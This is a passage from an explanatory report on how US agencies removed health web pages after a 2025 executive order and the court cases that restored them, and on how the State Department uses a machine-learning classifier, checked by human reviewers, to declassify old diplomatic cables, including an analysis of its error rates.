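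Patrick Romano, one of those editors, told authors that the agency had instructions to remove anything containing "transgender", "nonbinary" or "gender identity". "LGBTQ" was also a problem, because the T stands for transgender. An article on suicide risk had used that abbreviation when listing high-risk groups. An article on endometriosis, a condition in which cells similar to the lining of the uterus grow outside it, had mentioned transgender patients in its closing advice. The agency also removed an article about doctors copying and pasting notes into electronic health records.

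This was a keyword filter followed by a human check. No evidence has emerged that any of the health agencies used a classifier or a language model. It is less clear how the CDC and the FDA chose their pages, because the court opinions describe the orders those agencies received and the pages they removed, but not how they selected them.

It is hard to say how much Shofer's check achieved, because the court record doesn't include the criteria or the length of the original list. The check didn't save the endometriosis article. A slower, more careful check might have made no difference, since officials who later looked closely at the passage about transgender patients still insisted on deleting it. Removing the article that listed people at high risk of suicide was a false removal under the wording of the executive order, since such a list hardly "promotes" an ideology, but the search had correctly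 followed the instruction to remove any mention of the word.

Estimates of the number of missing pages vary. Becker's Hospital Review's *Court finds HHS wrongly scrubbed agency webpages* refers to hundreds of health pages believed to be missing. The New York Times counted more than 8,000 missing pages across more than a dozen federal websites by 2 February, over 3,000 of them from the CDC. Such counts depend on the date because agencies soon restored some pages.

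### The first order to restore pages

Doctors for America, a nonprofit organisation of physicians and medical trainees, sued OPM, HHS, the CDC and the FDA on 4 February. A week later, John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until the court can consider a case more fully. *Order* (Bates, 2025) gave the agencies until 11:59 that night to restore every page and dataset on the group's list to its 30 January version, and three more days to restore anything else that the group's members relied on to treat patients.

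To win an emergency order, the group had to show harm that no later ruling could repair. One member, Stephanie Liou, worked at a Chicago high school with a recent chlamydia outbreak. Liou used the CDC's guidance on sexually transmitted infections daily and could not afford the commercial alternatives. Another, Reshma Ramachandran, had to search for contraception guidance during 20-minute appointments. Some of Ramachandran's patients came by pre-booked transport and could not stay longer, and they might wait weeks for another visit.

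The government replied that doctors could still find copies on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. Bates was not persuaded. The archive does not save every page, and its copies do not appear in search engines, so a doctor would need to know about the archive and have the missing page's address.

The government also argued that the doctors had no right to sue. It cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision against doctors who had challenged looser FDA rules, which they said could lead to more patients needing their care. Bates found a much more direct link between cause and effect here, because the agencies had removed material that these doctors were using at work.

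The main legal ground was the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". An agency has to examine the relevant facts, give a reasoned explanation and consider the people who rely on its existing practice. The health agencies gave no explanation before removing the pages. The CDC later posted a notice that it was modifying its website to comply with the president's orders. Bates thought that even if the notice counted as an explanation, the removals would probably fail the test because no one had considered the doctors' reliance on the pages.

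Courts generally review only "final" agency actions under the APA. The government argued that maintaining a website was not an agency action, and that the removals were not final because the agencies might restore the pages and had already restored some. Bates answered that taking down pages, some of them decades old, was a definite decision, and that it was final even though an agency might change its mind.

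The second ground was the Paperwork Reduction Act, which also governs how agencies share information with the public. It requires "adequate notice" before an agency ends or substantially changes a "significant information dissemination product". HHS's guidelines include web pages in this term. The Act does not define "significant", so Bates used the dictionary meaning, "important", and found that pages guiding medical treatment probably qualified. On this reading, the public has a right to access an important page between the notice and the removal, and readers could use that time to save a copy or point out that the agency had flagged the page by mistake.

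Bates ruled only on which side was likely to win, and left open a broader argument that the Act guarantees "timely and equitable access" to whatever an agency has already published. The agencies later read the notice duty narrowly, saying in May that they had reviewed their pages and found none that required notice. They still named four pages for which they would give it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*.

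Before the emergency order was due to expire on 25 February, the agencies proposed a "rolling review", in which each page would stay up until staff decided what to change or remove. Bates let the order expire because of that promise, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS may conduct 'rolling review' of health web pages*.

### The final ruling and its limits

The City of San Francisco joined the lawsuit in February, and the plaintiffs added seven more health agencies as defendants. Both sides then asked Bates to decide the case without a trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argued that OPM had only offered guidance, that HHS had reasonably complied with the president's order, and that "simply making information unavailable to the public" did not violate the Paperwork Reduction Act.

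On 2 July Bates ruled mostly for the plaintiffs, based on his findings about the two memos, from OPM and HHS, that had set off the removals. He found that OPM had no legal authority to issue its memo, which was plainly a command because it set eleven specific tasks and underlined the deadline. He also found both memos arbitrary. Law&Crime's *'Ill-conceived from the beginning'* (2025) quotes his finding that the agencies had "analyzed almost nothing" before acting. Bates described their policy as "remove first and assess later". The agencies could have cut an offending word and kept the rest of the page, and the executive order had left them time to do so.

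The government warned that losing would threaten its ability to choose "what to say and what not to say". Bates replied that it could say what it liked about gender ideology, as long as it followed the procedures Congress had set. For the same reason, he refused to forbid future removals. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Judge vacates Trump administration's removal of health web pages* that the agencies could go "back to the drawing board" and write a lawful policy. With better reasons and more time, they might lawfully remove many of the same pages.

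Bates cancelled both memos and told the plaintiffs to list the pages they relied on. The agencies had to restore those pages to their 29 January versions and file weekly progress reports. The list had 222 entries. A week before the work ended, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Fourteenth Compliance Report* (2025) recorded 193 pages that complied with the order, 27 that the order did not cover and two still to review. On 12 December, the department's *Defendants' Final Compliance Report* (2025) added those two to the pages that complied, bringing the total to 195.

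The agencies had chosen what to remove in about two days, but checking 222 pages one by one took more than five months, a period that included a government shutdown. Many of the pages had probably been back online since February, so the five months don't measure how long readers went without them.

The figure of 195 out of 222, or 88%, is not an error rate. The plaintiffs had picked pages that mattered to them, and the agencies restored these because the memos behind the removals were unlawful. Bates did not decide page by page whether the content promoted gender ideology. Some pages, such as one on HIV among transgender people, clearly matched the rule as the agencies applied it. Others look more like false removals, including guidance on progestin-only contraceptive pills and on giving a vaccine against the respiratory virus RSV to "pregnant people", a phrase that a search may have flagged.

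The government did not appeal in time, and it paid Doctors for America $55,000 in legal costs. In *Federal government restores access to critical public health data* (2025), the San Francisco City Attorney welcomed the return of the 195 pages, calling them "websites".

When the agencies restored the pages under the February order, they added a disclaimer that included the words "extremely inaccurate and disconnected from the immutable biological reality". A doctor could therefore open official medical guidance and find that the government rejected part of it. The plaintiffs challenged the disclaimer, but Bates held that they had not shown that it injured them.

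### The articles on the patient-safety site

Gordon Schiff and Celeste Royce, who wrote the PSNet articles on suicide and endometriosis respectively, both teach at Harvard Medical School. On 6 February 2025, Romano told them that the agency would repost their work if they removed "transgender" and "LGBTQ". Schiff would have to cut three words from the suicide article's list of risk groups, and Royce would have to cut the endometriosis article's final sentence. Readers would see an editor's note that the article had been changed to comply with the executive order.

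Schiff refused, saying that the change would remove accurate, peer-reviewed information. As a compromise, Royce offered to write that endometriosis could occur in any woman and was "a rare but possible diagnosis in men". The agency rejected this, accepted it on 10 February and rejected it again two days later. Romano explained that other decision-makers would not allow any reference to transgender people, "no matter how hidden". Four more teams of authors had received similar offers, and none had accepted by then.

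Schiff and Royce sued OPM, HHS and the patient-safety agency on 12 March, relying on the APA and the right to free speech. The government can generally choose what it says in its own name, so a free speech claim would have been little help to readers of the CDC's own guidance. PSNet, however, published outside doctors under a notice that their articles did not necessarily represent the agency's views. In its brief for the two doctors, the ACLU (2025) argued that this made the site a "limited public forum", meaning a place the government opens to outside speakers for a particular purpose. The government may restrict such a forum to certain subjects, such as patient safety, but may not exclude people because of their point of view.

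Judge Leo Sorokin, in Boston, found that the doctors would probably win, and called the removal "a textbook example of viewpoint discrimination". The government had argued that the doctors had no standing and that a similar lawsuit in Washington prevented theirs from going ahead. Sorokin rejected both arguments. The government also pointed out that its contract with the company that maintained PSNet had ended on 24 March, soon after the lawsuit began, and that it was not clear whether anyone could still post to the site.

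On 23 May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) gave the agencies seven days to restore "complete, unaltered versions" of both articles and of all other privately authored content they had removed from PSNet under the executive order. The articles were back on 27 May, so restoring them can't have been very difficult technically.

The agencies then asked Sorokin to dismiss the case because the articles were online again, but he refused in September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Schiff v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, a defendant that restores something under a court order still has to show that it is unlikely to remove it again. The two sides settled in February 2026. The ACLU of Massachusetts says the agreement keeps the articles up and bars the government from removing others from PSNet on the basis of the executive order or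 the OPM memo. Doctors for America's case brought back many more pages but won no such protection against future removals.

In a law article on missing health information, Hoffman (2026) argues that people harmed by the removal of health pages have a good chance of getting a court order to restore the pages but are unlikely to win damages. If that is right, the remedy depends on how quickly someone notices a removal, because courts can shorten a page's absence but will rarely compensate anyone for it.

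### How outsiders find missing pages

Agencies seldom publish a list of what they have removed, so outsiders usually have to make their own. Their main resource is the Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages from time to time. Each copy, or *snapshot*, has the date and time in its address. Bates's opinion quotes a snapshot of the CDC's notice about modifying its website. The number 20250205035604 in the snapshot's address means the archive saved the page at 3:56 a.m. Universal Time on 5 February 2025.

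To search a whole site, someone first builds a *baseline*, a list of the addresses that worked before the suspected removals. These can come from the archive's index or from the site's sitemap, its own list of pages. A program then requests each address and records the server's reply, which is normally 200 for a page that loads, 404 for a missing page and 301 for a redirect. The checker repeats this over several days to rule out a temporary fault, then opens the last good snapshot of each missing page to see what it contained.

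Snapshots also give the rough date of a removal. If the archive saved a working page on 28 January and an error message on 3 February, the page disappeared within those six days. If the archive visits a page only twice a year, the gap might be six months.

Some pages that seem to be missing have only moved. The government's list in the Doctors for America case includes a page about HIV-prevention drugs that now has a different address on the CDC's site, and a director's letter that is now in the CDC's online archive. A program that checked only the original addresses could count both as removals, so someone has to follow the redirects and search for the missing pages by title.

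Other methods find changes that a link check would overlook:

| Method | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking links | Dead addresses and redirects | Edits to a page that still loads |
| Comparing a live page's text with a snapshot | Added, deleted or replaced words | Pages with no earlier snapshot |
| Counting a site's pages each week | A sudden fall in the total | Removals offset by new pages |
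| Comparing a dataset with an independent copy | Missing rows, renamed columns, changed values | Data that nobody copied in time |

Comparing text takes more work than checking links. Web pages change constantly for trivial reasons, such as a new menu or an updated date, so a program that reports every difference will produce many false alarms. A more useful program extracts the main text from each version and shows a person only the words that differ.

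In 2026, at least 2,200 pages disappeared from the website of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, and more than 1,600 from the Energy Department's. To check the first figure, an outsider would test each CFPB address that the archive had saved before the removals and count the missing pages, excluding any that had moved. The result is a minimum because it omits removed pages that the archive had not saved. It also includes any pages that staff would have retired anyway, so it is more informative when compared with the number that disappear in an ordinary month.

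Outsiders can also read the archived copies for clues to how the pages were chosen. Skimming all 3,800 missing pages at two minutes each would take one person about 127 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. Suppose half of the missing CFPB pages contained the same few words. Either a keyword filter or an official who had decided to drop a subject could have produced that pattern. Searching the surviving pages for the same words would help to distinguish the two. If hundreds of pages with those words were still online, a site-wide filter would be an unlikely explanation, as with the Pentagon's Code Talker articles.

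### What a missing page cannot show

Silent edits are easy to overlook. If Schiff had agreed to cut the three words, the article would have returned to its old address, and a link checker would have marked it as intact. The patient-safety agency at least planned to tell readers about its edits. People noticed the Pentagon's edit to the restored page about Charles Rogers because they had the original to compare.

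Removals from databases are even harder to detect. Many government databases show their records only in response to a search, and the archive's software typically saves the empty search form without the records. Outsiders will quickly notice if an entire database goes offline, as happened in 2025 when the White House budget office took down a public database showing how the executive branch distributes the money that Congress approves. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) held that the office had broken the law, since Congress can require the executive branch to publish this information. Deleting 50 records from a database that stayed online would attract much less attention, and proving it would require a full copy from before the change.

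Pages that the archive never saved are the worst case, because there may be no public evidence that they existed. They are likely to be obscure, with few links from other pages.

A complete list of removals would not show which were errors, because a 404 message looks the same whether a keyword filter flagged the page, an official chose it or someone was tidying up old material. Outsiders know about the word searches at PSNet because the government was sued and filed a statement from Shofer in its defense.

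The 27 pages outside Bates's final order show how difficult it is for outsiders to tell why a page was changed or removed. The plaintiffs knew the material well and had submitted these pages with the rest. In a September filing that covered three of them, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) said that if the agencies had changed or removed the pages at all, neither memo was the reason. That may well be true, but only the agencies knew the reason, and snapshots could show only whether a page had changed.

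## The State Department's classifier for declassifying cables

Since 2022 the State Department has used a classifier to help decide which old diplomatic cables, the formal messages between Washington and an embassy or consulate, to declassify. It has published counts of how often the classifier disagreed with its staff, while the Pentagon and the health agencies published no such counts for the pages they took down. Here a false removal is a harmless cable kept secret, and a missed item is a released cable that still contains a secret.

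### The 25-year rule

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs classified information. Section 3.3 automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years unless the agency exempts them, for example because they would identify a confidential source. A cable that nobody has had time to read is therefore declassified too. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), by the data scientists who built the classifier, calls this a national security risk.

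Three officials explained the workload in FedScoop's *The Department of State's pilot project approach to AI adoption*. About six reviewers worked all year on cables that were turning 25. They had between 112,000 and 133,000 cables to review for each of the years 1995 to 1997. In most years they could not read them all, so they began with those most likely to need an exemption. The department wrote more than 650,000 classified cables in 2006, which will come due for review in 2031. The number of classified emails doubled every two years after 2001 and passed 12 million in 2018.

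Reviewers already had some help from keyword searches. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the classifier, described these searches at a public meeting in September 2023 (transcript in Office of Government Information Services, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023). Staff searched for "dirty words", some of which were themselves classified. An acronym could match part of an ordinary word, and a search for one version of an official's name would miss cables that used only a job title.

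Stein had also noticed that reviewers usually declassified 98% to 99% of what they read. It seemed wasteful for six people to spend a year approving nearly everything. The high declassification rate also makes accuracy alone a poor measure of the classifier.

### The test on 1997 cables

Five data scientists worked on the pilot from October 2022 to January 2023. They started with cables because these all have the same layout of headers, subject tags and captions, although some older data needed cleaning. An email with three different attachments would have been much harder.

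The team trained the model on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about confidential and secret cables from 1995 and 1996. The model then gave every new cable a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for cables that looked more like those reviewers had exempted from declassification. The team did not include top secret cables.

The team then chose two thresholds. Officials used 0.10 and 0.90 as examples in talks, but the results in the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) come from a stricter setting. The model recommended release only for scores below 0.01 and exemption only for scores above 0.90, and a person decided everything in between.

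To test the model, the team ran it on 78,023 cables from 1997 that people had also reviewed. The earliest runs were only 50% to 60% accurate, according to Stein, so declassifying everything would have been far more accurate. Some of the strange results came from the way the data was structured rather than from the cables' content. After several rounds of adjustment, the model produced the results below. The exact counts in the first two rows come from the slides, and the approximate numbers are calculated from the department's statement that reviewers had exempted 3.47% of the whole set.

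| Model's decision | Reviewers declassified it | Reviewers exempted it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,361 | 346 | 48,707 |
| Exempt | 164 | 719 | 883 |
| Unsure | about 26,790 | about 1,640 | 28,433 |
| Total | about 75,320 | about 2,710 | 78,023 |

The model made a decision on 49,590 cables, or 64% of the set, and matched the reviewers on 98.97% of those. The department judged this good enough to use the model on the next year's cables.

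### The live review of 1998 cables

The 1998 cables came due for review in 2023, and this time the team had no completed human review to compare the results with. It used thresholds that had given an error rate of about 1% in testing. Of 121,536 cables, the model marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for exemption, or 61% in total. It could not confidently classify the other 47,218. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the review program, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that the process took 20 minutes of computing.

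Reviewers then checked 3,014 cables, or 2.5% of the year's total. These included all 1,427 cables that the model marked for exemption and a random 2.2% of those it marked for release, which came to 1,587. The sample was therefore only partly random, though Stehle and colleagues call it a 2.5% random sample. Reviewers agreed with 99.9% of the release decisions, so they must have objected to only one or two. They agreed with 86.9% of the exemptions and would have released the remaining 190 or so cables.

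The data scientists retrained the model on these corrections and ran it again. The share of cables marked for release rose from 60% to 91%, and the share marked uncertain fell from 39% to 8%. Stehle and colleagues attribute the change to the retraining in one place and to the reviewers' work on uncertain cables in another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

In a second check, reviewers read 2,037 of the cables now marked for release and agreed with 99.5% of the decisions. They also read 405 that the model had marked as exempt and agreed with only 58.1% of those decisions, though the team had expected 85%. The department traced this to reviewers who had misinterpreted the declassification guidance, and says it solved the problem by going over the policy with them.

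The department declassified 98% of the 1998 cables and exempted 2%. People decided 20% of the cases, including every exemption. For the other 80%, about 97,000 cables, the department accepted the model's decision to release. Apart from the samples, nobody needed to read those cables before the department declassified them.

### Cost and time saved

The tool cost about $400,000 to develop and train, according to Federal News Network. The three officials who wrote for FedScoop forecast that it would save almost $8 million in labour over ten years. While the 1998 review was still under way, Charlston said the tool had cut labour by more than 60%, even after counting the data scientists' time. By the end, Stehle and colleagues reported that it had saved over 80% of reviewers' time. The annual review now takes 20 weeks.

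The department reports its savings as percentages, not hours. If each of the six reviewers works 1,800 hours a year, the team has 10,800 hours, or a little over five minutes for each 1998 cable. An 80% saving would be about 8,600 hours. Some of that is work nobody would have done without the classifier, since the team rarely finished a full year's cables.

The savings may not last long. When the 650,000 cables from 2006 come due for review, people would have to read 130,000 of them if the model still left them 20%. That is more than the entire collection for 1998. The model will have to improve, or the department will need to hire reviewers or accept more risk.

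### Why the published figures differ

Officials and reporters have described the model as 96%, 97%, 97% to 99%, and 99.5% accurate. These figures come from different sets of cables, and some measure only one kind of decision.

| Figure | What it measures | Number of cables |
|---|---|---|
| 96.53% | Score for declassifying everything, with no model | 78,023 from 1997 |
| 98.97% | Match with reviewers on all the model's decisions | 49,590 from 1997 |
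| 99.29% | Match on decisions to declassify | 48,707 from 1997 |
| 81.43% | Match on decisions to exempt | 883 from 1997 |
| 99.9% | Match on decisions to declassify, first live check | 1,587 from 1998 |
| 99.5% | Match on decisions to declassify, second live check | 2,037 from 1998 |
| 58.1% | Match on decisions to exempt, second live check | 405 from 1998 |

The 96% figure comes from Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, then the department's chief data scientist, who told the September 2023 meeting that the pilot had achieved "something around 96% agreement with human reviewers". The figure also appears in the certified minutes, in the Office of Government Information Services' *September 7* (2023), and in Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing*. But the only number close to 96% on the slide Altamirano Rayo was presenting is the baseline of 96.53%, the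 score the department could have achieved without a model by declassifying everything. Altamirano Rayo seems to have read out the wrong line. If so, the press reported the baseline as the model's accuracy.

The 97% figure is harder to trace. The officials writing for FedScoop reported "over 97 percent" agreement and a workload cut of over 65%, but the published test had 98.97% agreement and a 63.56% cut. The officials' figures may come from a version with looser thresholds, which would decide more cables and make more mistakes. Stein also cited 97% in October 2023 and said that some of the remaining 3% reflected problems with data quality rather than the review decisions.

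The department's 2023 report on its FOIA work gave a range of 97% to 99% for agreement with human reviews. *Using Machine Learning for Document Reviews and Searches* (Stein, 2023) includes that passage. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, part of a series that Microsoft paid for, later applied the range to the whole group of more than 78,000 cables. That can't be right, because the model made no decision on 28,433 of them.

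### Compared with releasing everything

To its credit, the department printed the baseline next to its own result, but the comparison between 98.97% and 96.53% is not quite fair. The model's score covers only the cables that were easy for it to classify, while the baseline covers all of them. Reviewers had exempted 1,065 of the 49,590 cables that the model decided, so declassifying all 49,590 would have scored 97.85%. The model made 510 errors, about half the 1,065 that this simple rule would have made.

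The model's handling of cables that reviewers wanted to keep secret is a better test. The 1997 set had about 2,710 of these. The model correctly marked 719 as exempt, left about 1,640 for a person to review and marked 346 for release. About one in eight would therefore have been released unread, unless a random check or another safeguard caught it. The error rate looks much lower in the 99.29% figure because that figure counts the 346 errors against 48,707 release decisions, nearly all of them easy.

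The sorting was still useful. Under the department's procedure, reviewers would have read the exempt and unsure groups, which made up 38% of the cables and contained 87% of those that needed exemption. A random selection of the same size would have contained only about 38% of the cables that needed exemption.

Reviewers would have released 164 of the 883 cables that the model marked as exempt. The model made more than twice as many errors of the opposite kind, marking cables for release that reviewers would have exempted. Charlston described the model as overprotective by design, because so many of its exemptions were wrong, but what makes the system protective is its very low threshold for release, which sends many doubtful cables to a person.

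The 99.5% from the second live check also needs a margin of error. It means that reviewers disagreed with 10 or 11 of the 2,037 release decisions. The Wilson method, which works well for rare events, gives a range for the true rate of disagreement:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of disagreements in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 10 disagreements, *p* is 0.49% and the range is 0.27% to 0.90%. Agreement was therefore probably between 99.1% and 99.7%. That range is a little narrower than the department's estimate of 99%, plus or minus one percentage point.

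If the sample was typical of the roughly 97,000 cables that the department released on the model's advice, reviewers would have wanted to exempt between 260 and 880 of them. Reviewers exempted about 2,430 of the 1998 cables. On these figures, the model and the reviewers together found between 73% and 90% of the cables that reviewers would have kept secret. Declassifying every cable would have matched 98% of the final decisions without finding any of the cables that reviewers wanted to exempt.

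These counts give every exempt cable equal weight, though one might name a living informant and another might contain a rude remark about a long-retired minister. The department has not described the contents of the 346 cables, so outsiders can't tell how serious the errors were.

Jason Baron, a University of Maryland professor who sat on the FOIA committee, raised this risk with Stein. Baron said that a 2% error rate would mean 20,000 errors in a million documents, and asked what would happen when one of them became a front-page story. At the rate in the 1997 test, a million cables would include about 4,400 that the model wrongly marked for release. Stein accepted that this could happen, but asked whether the department should "just not release anything". Stein added that people make mistakes too, and that the department does a final check for private details and information protected by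 other laws before posting cables online.

It is fair to compare the classifier with six people who cannot review all the cables, because under the 25-year rule a department that falls behind doesn't keep its secrets safe. But the department has not published an estimate of how many secrets those six people used to miss.

### Learning from imperfect reviewers

All of these figures treat a reviewer's decision as the correct answer. Stein told the committee that the team had "assumed that our human reviews from 1995 and 1996 were perfect", which was "of course a risk".

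David Kirby, who manages the department's electronic archive, gave some evidence that the human reviews were not perfect. When the team showed reviewers the 1997 cables on which the model and the earlier reviewer had disagreed, the reviewers sided with the model in many cases. Kirby concluded that a 2% error rate might be better than the human one. That may be true, but rechecking disagreements can only lower the model's measured error rate. The team seems not to have rechecked cases where the model and the earlier reviewer agreed, so if both had wrongly kept a harmless cable secret, it still counted as a correct decision.

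Historians worry most about errors of this kind. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, asked in *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) whether such a model learns from agencies' first decisions or from those that survived a challenge. It noted that agencies release more in about a third of appeals, and that an independent panel drawn from several agencies overrules their declassification decisions 70% of the time. People choose which decisions to challenge, so the rates for ordinary cables would be lower. The reported rates still suggest that first decisions lean towards secrecy, and a classifier trained on those decisions would copy that tendency.

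The department trained its model on ordinary reviews. Lauren Harper, who represented the National Security Archive on the committee, asked whether the department's separate pilot for FOIA searches used records from appeals or lawsuits. Stein called it "a great idea" that the department had not yet tried.

To guard against copied over-classification, a person checks every cable before the department exempts it. In the first live check, reviewers overruled the model on about 190 cables that it would have kept secret. This safeguard depends on how independently reviewers judge. According to Kirby, the model sorts the cables into groups before reviewers see them, so a reviewer who opens a cable from the "exempt" group already knows the model's decision. Grossman and Cormack advise against this. The reviewers did not simply approve every exemption, but they may have trusted the model more on the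 release group, where they rarely found errors.

The 58.1% result is also a reason to doubt the 99.5%. Reviewers had misread the guidance, which apparently made them too willing to release cables that the model had marked as exempt. If the same people made the same mistake when checking the 2,037 release decisions, they would have agreed with the model too easily. The department has not said whether anyone repeated that part of the check.

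World events can also introduce topics that are missing from the training data. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, so a model trained on cables from 1995 to 1997 had no examples about those tests. A subject can become sensitive again decades later, too. Charlston wrote that the team retrained the model to account for new topics and current concerns. During the pilot, the team concluded that the department's Office of the Historian could help improve later versions by advising on events in the years under review. Historians could identify subjects that were sensitive at the time or have since become harmless, which the old labels alone would not reveal.

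Officials have promised throughout that people will stay involved. Altamirano Rayo said that the model handles "the tedious parts" and leaves critical decisions to staff, and Charlston wrote that human experts exercise "final judgment". This is accurate for exemptions and for cables the model cannot classify confidently. For most releases, staff exercise their judgment in advance by setting a threshold and checking a sample, and they do not read each cable. Charlston acknowledged in the same article that the department was willing to "surrender some direct human oversight". This may well be a sensible choice, since about 99% of those cables are probably safe to release.

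### After the first live year

The department posted its first machine-reviewed cables in autumn 2023. They dated from late 1997 and included a summary of a meeting between Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Nelson Mandela. By June 2024, the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024). That is too many for 1997 and 1998 alone, so the total probably includes cables from later years, cables used for training, or both.

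The model was less successful at identifying information that belonged to other agencies. A cable may quote a CIA report, for example, and the CIA must then decide whether that part can be released. Stein said the model sometimes missed these cables because it had far fewer examples to learn from. The State Department told the June 2024 meeting that it was improving a separate model for these referrals and had begun to test its methods on files such as memos. It was also designing a dashboard to monitor the model's performance.

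In December 2024, Timothy Kootz, who then oversaw the department's records, told historians that about 3% of cables had been exempted or referred to another agency, according to the Office of the Historian's minutes, *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024* (2024). His office was working to "open the floodgates" for records from 1997 onwards. David Langbart of the National Archives asked what notices would mark the missing cables, since researchers need to know what the department has held back. Without such notices, a cable withheld by mistake would be hard to detect.

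The State Department has published cables more slowly than it has reviewed them. Its *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) shows that in March 2025 it was still posting cables from 1997, in monthly batches. The department does not seem to have published an error table for any year after 1998, or to have extended the model to the millions of classified emails that will come due for declassification review in the 2030s and 2040s.

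Outside scrutiny has also become harder. In January 2025 the journalist Dillon Bergin asked the department for its internal audits and safety assessments of the program (*Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*). The department eventually replied and closed the request, but no audit seems to have become public. The historians' advisory committee, which had received regular updates on declassification, cancelled its September and December 2025 meetings, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025).

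A recent waiver reduces the State Department's review work without AI. In June 2026, the department told other agencies that they could declassify more kinds of its information dated 2006 or earlier without asking it first (Powers, 2026, *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*). Neither its staff nor a model needs to review the records the waiver covers.

### The Defense Department's research project

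The Defense Department has a similarly large volume of electronic records and has paid for research into tools for its own reviewers. Michael Brundage, of a University of Maryland security and intelligence laboratory, presented the project with a Pentagon official at the June 2024 meeting. In their slides for the department, they wrote that declassification "is — and must remain — inherently human-centric", and that technology could assist reviewers but "will never supplant humans".

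The State Department's model gives a reviewer a score, such as 0.55, without identifying what might be sensitive in the cable. The Maryland team wants its software to show the reason. It uses a separate model for each exemption rule, and each model highlights the words that triggered it. In a demonstration on unclassified documents about the Vietnam War, one filter highlighted references to Agent Orange and napalm, and another looked for mentions of neutral countries. A reviewer could hover over a highlighted phrase to see why the software had marked it. A search for "M-16 rifles" near "dying" also found passages with "died", which an exact keyword search would miss.

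The team also sketched a full review process. Software would first look for classification markings, then for information belonging to other agencies, and then for nuclear or intelligence secrets that nobody had marked. It would then apply the exemption rules. Some of these depend on a single word, and the team thought software could apply them automatically. Others would "always require human review", and for those the software would only collect the relevant context.

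In the Defense Department's design, a computer could apparently keep a document secret because it contained a listed word. The State Department lets its model release cables that nobody has read, but not withhold them. The Defense Department's approach would better protect secrets that always involve the same words, but it could also bring back the false matches that Stein described in the old keyword searches, unless a person reviewed them.

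Brundage used one real, unclassified cable to show how the two departments' tools might work together. The State Department's model could not classify the cable with confidence, and the Defense model then identified an exemption that might apply. The researchers proposed a trial in which each department would test the other's methods on its own documents. The current phase of the project was due to end in June 2026, but neither department seems to have published results from such a trial. The 2024 presentation included no error rates for the Defense tools.

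## The Kennedy files and the National Archives' screening for personal data

Declassifying a document and checking it for personal details are separate jobs, so a document can pass one check and fail the other. In March 2025 the US government declassified and published more than 60,000 pages about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. The pages contained the Social Security numbers of more than 400 people. The error here was a failure to remove information, unlike the Pentagon's false removals. The head of US intelligence later credited AI with speeding up the release, but it is far from clear that AI contributed to the error.

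### How archivists look for personal details

In the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) staff directive *NARA 1601* (2002), "review" means checking a document for classified information, and "screening" means checking it for anything else that a FOIA exemption covers, such as private details. NARA's archivists do the screening, but they can't declassify another agency's secrets. For example, if an agency is protecting a field agent's name, only that agency can release it, according to the NARA Office of Inspector General's *NARA's Compliance with The President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act* (2018).

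How closely archivists screen a record for personal data depends mainly on its age. The National Archives staff guide *PII considerations in screening archival records* (PII is personally identifiable information) calls for spot-checks of records between 30 and 75 years old, and more thorough screening if archivists find something sensitive. Records older than 75 years need no privacy screening. A similar National Archives guide, *Privacy Considerations in screening archival records*, lists the Social Security numbers of living people, even shortened ones, among the details to look for in any records being screened, whatever their age.

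Other details require more judgement. A National Archives regulation lets staff withhold private facts about a living person, such as medical treatment, if the events are less than 75 years old and the facts are not known to be public already. An archivist who finds a hospital stay mentioned in a 1975 memo has to work out whether the patient is still alive and whether the stay was ever made public, and the memo may not contain either answer.

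Putting records online has made screening mistakes more dangerous. The National Archives' *NARA 1607, Handling Sensitive Personally Identifiable Information (PII) in Open Archival Materials* (2015) warns that identity thieves can match a number in an old file with details elsewhere on the internet. The directive allows the agency to withdraw an open record only if the risk to privacy clearly outweighs the public's interest in seeing it.

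The Kennedy files had received far more attention than a spot check. A 1992 law required agencies to presume that every record about the assassination should be public, and set October 2017 as the deadline for full release unless the president allowed a delay. NARA began serious planning in January 2014. Its team scanned thousands of documents that agencies had partly or wholly withheld, identified which agencies had secrets in each, and sent those agencies lists of what it planned to release. It also hosted one agency's staff for five months. NARA then released 34,873 documents on six dates in 2017, fewer than half of them without redactions.

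This process was so slow that in March 2018, more than 25 years after the law passed, 21,890 documents still had something withheld. President Trump therefore had some reason to be impatient with it in 2025. But the law also allowed agencies to hold back details whose release would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, and NARA had used that provision. *Statement of John Davisson* (Davisson, 2025), testimony to a congressional task force on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes how NARA had earlier checked extensively for living people's Social Security numbers and asked to delay their release.

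### Sixty thousand pages in a day

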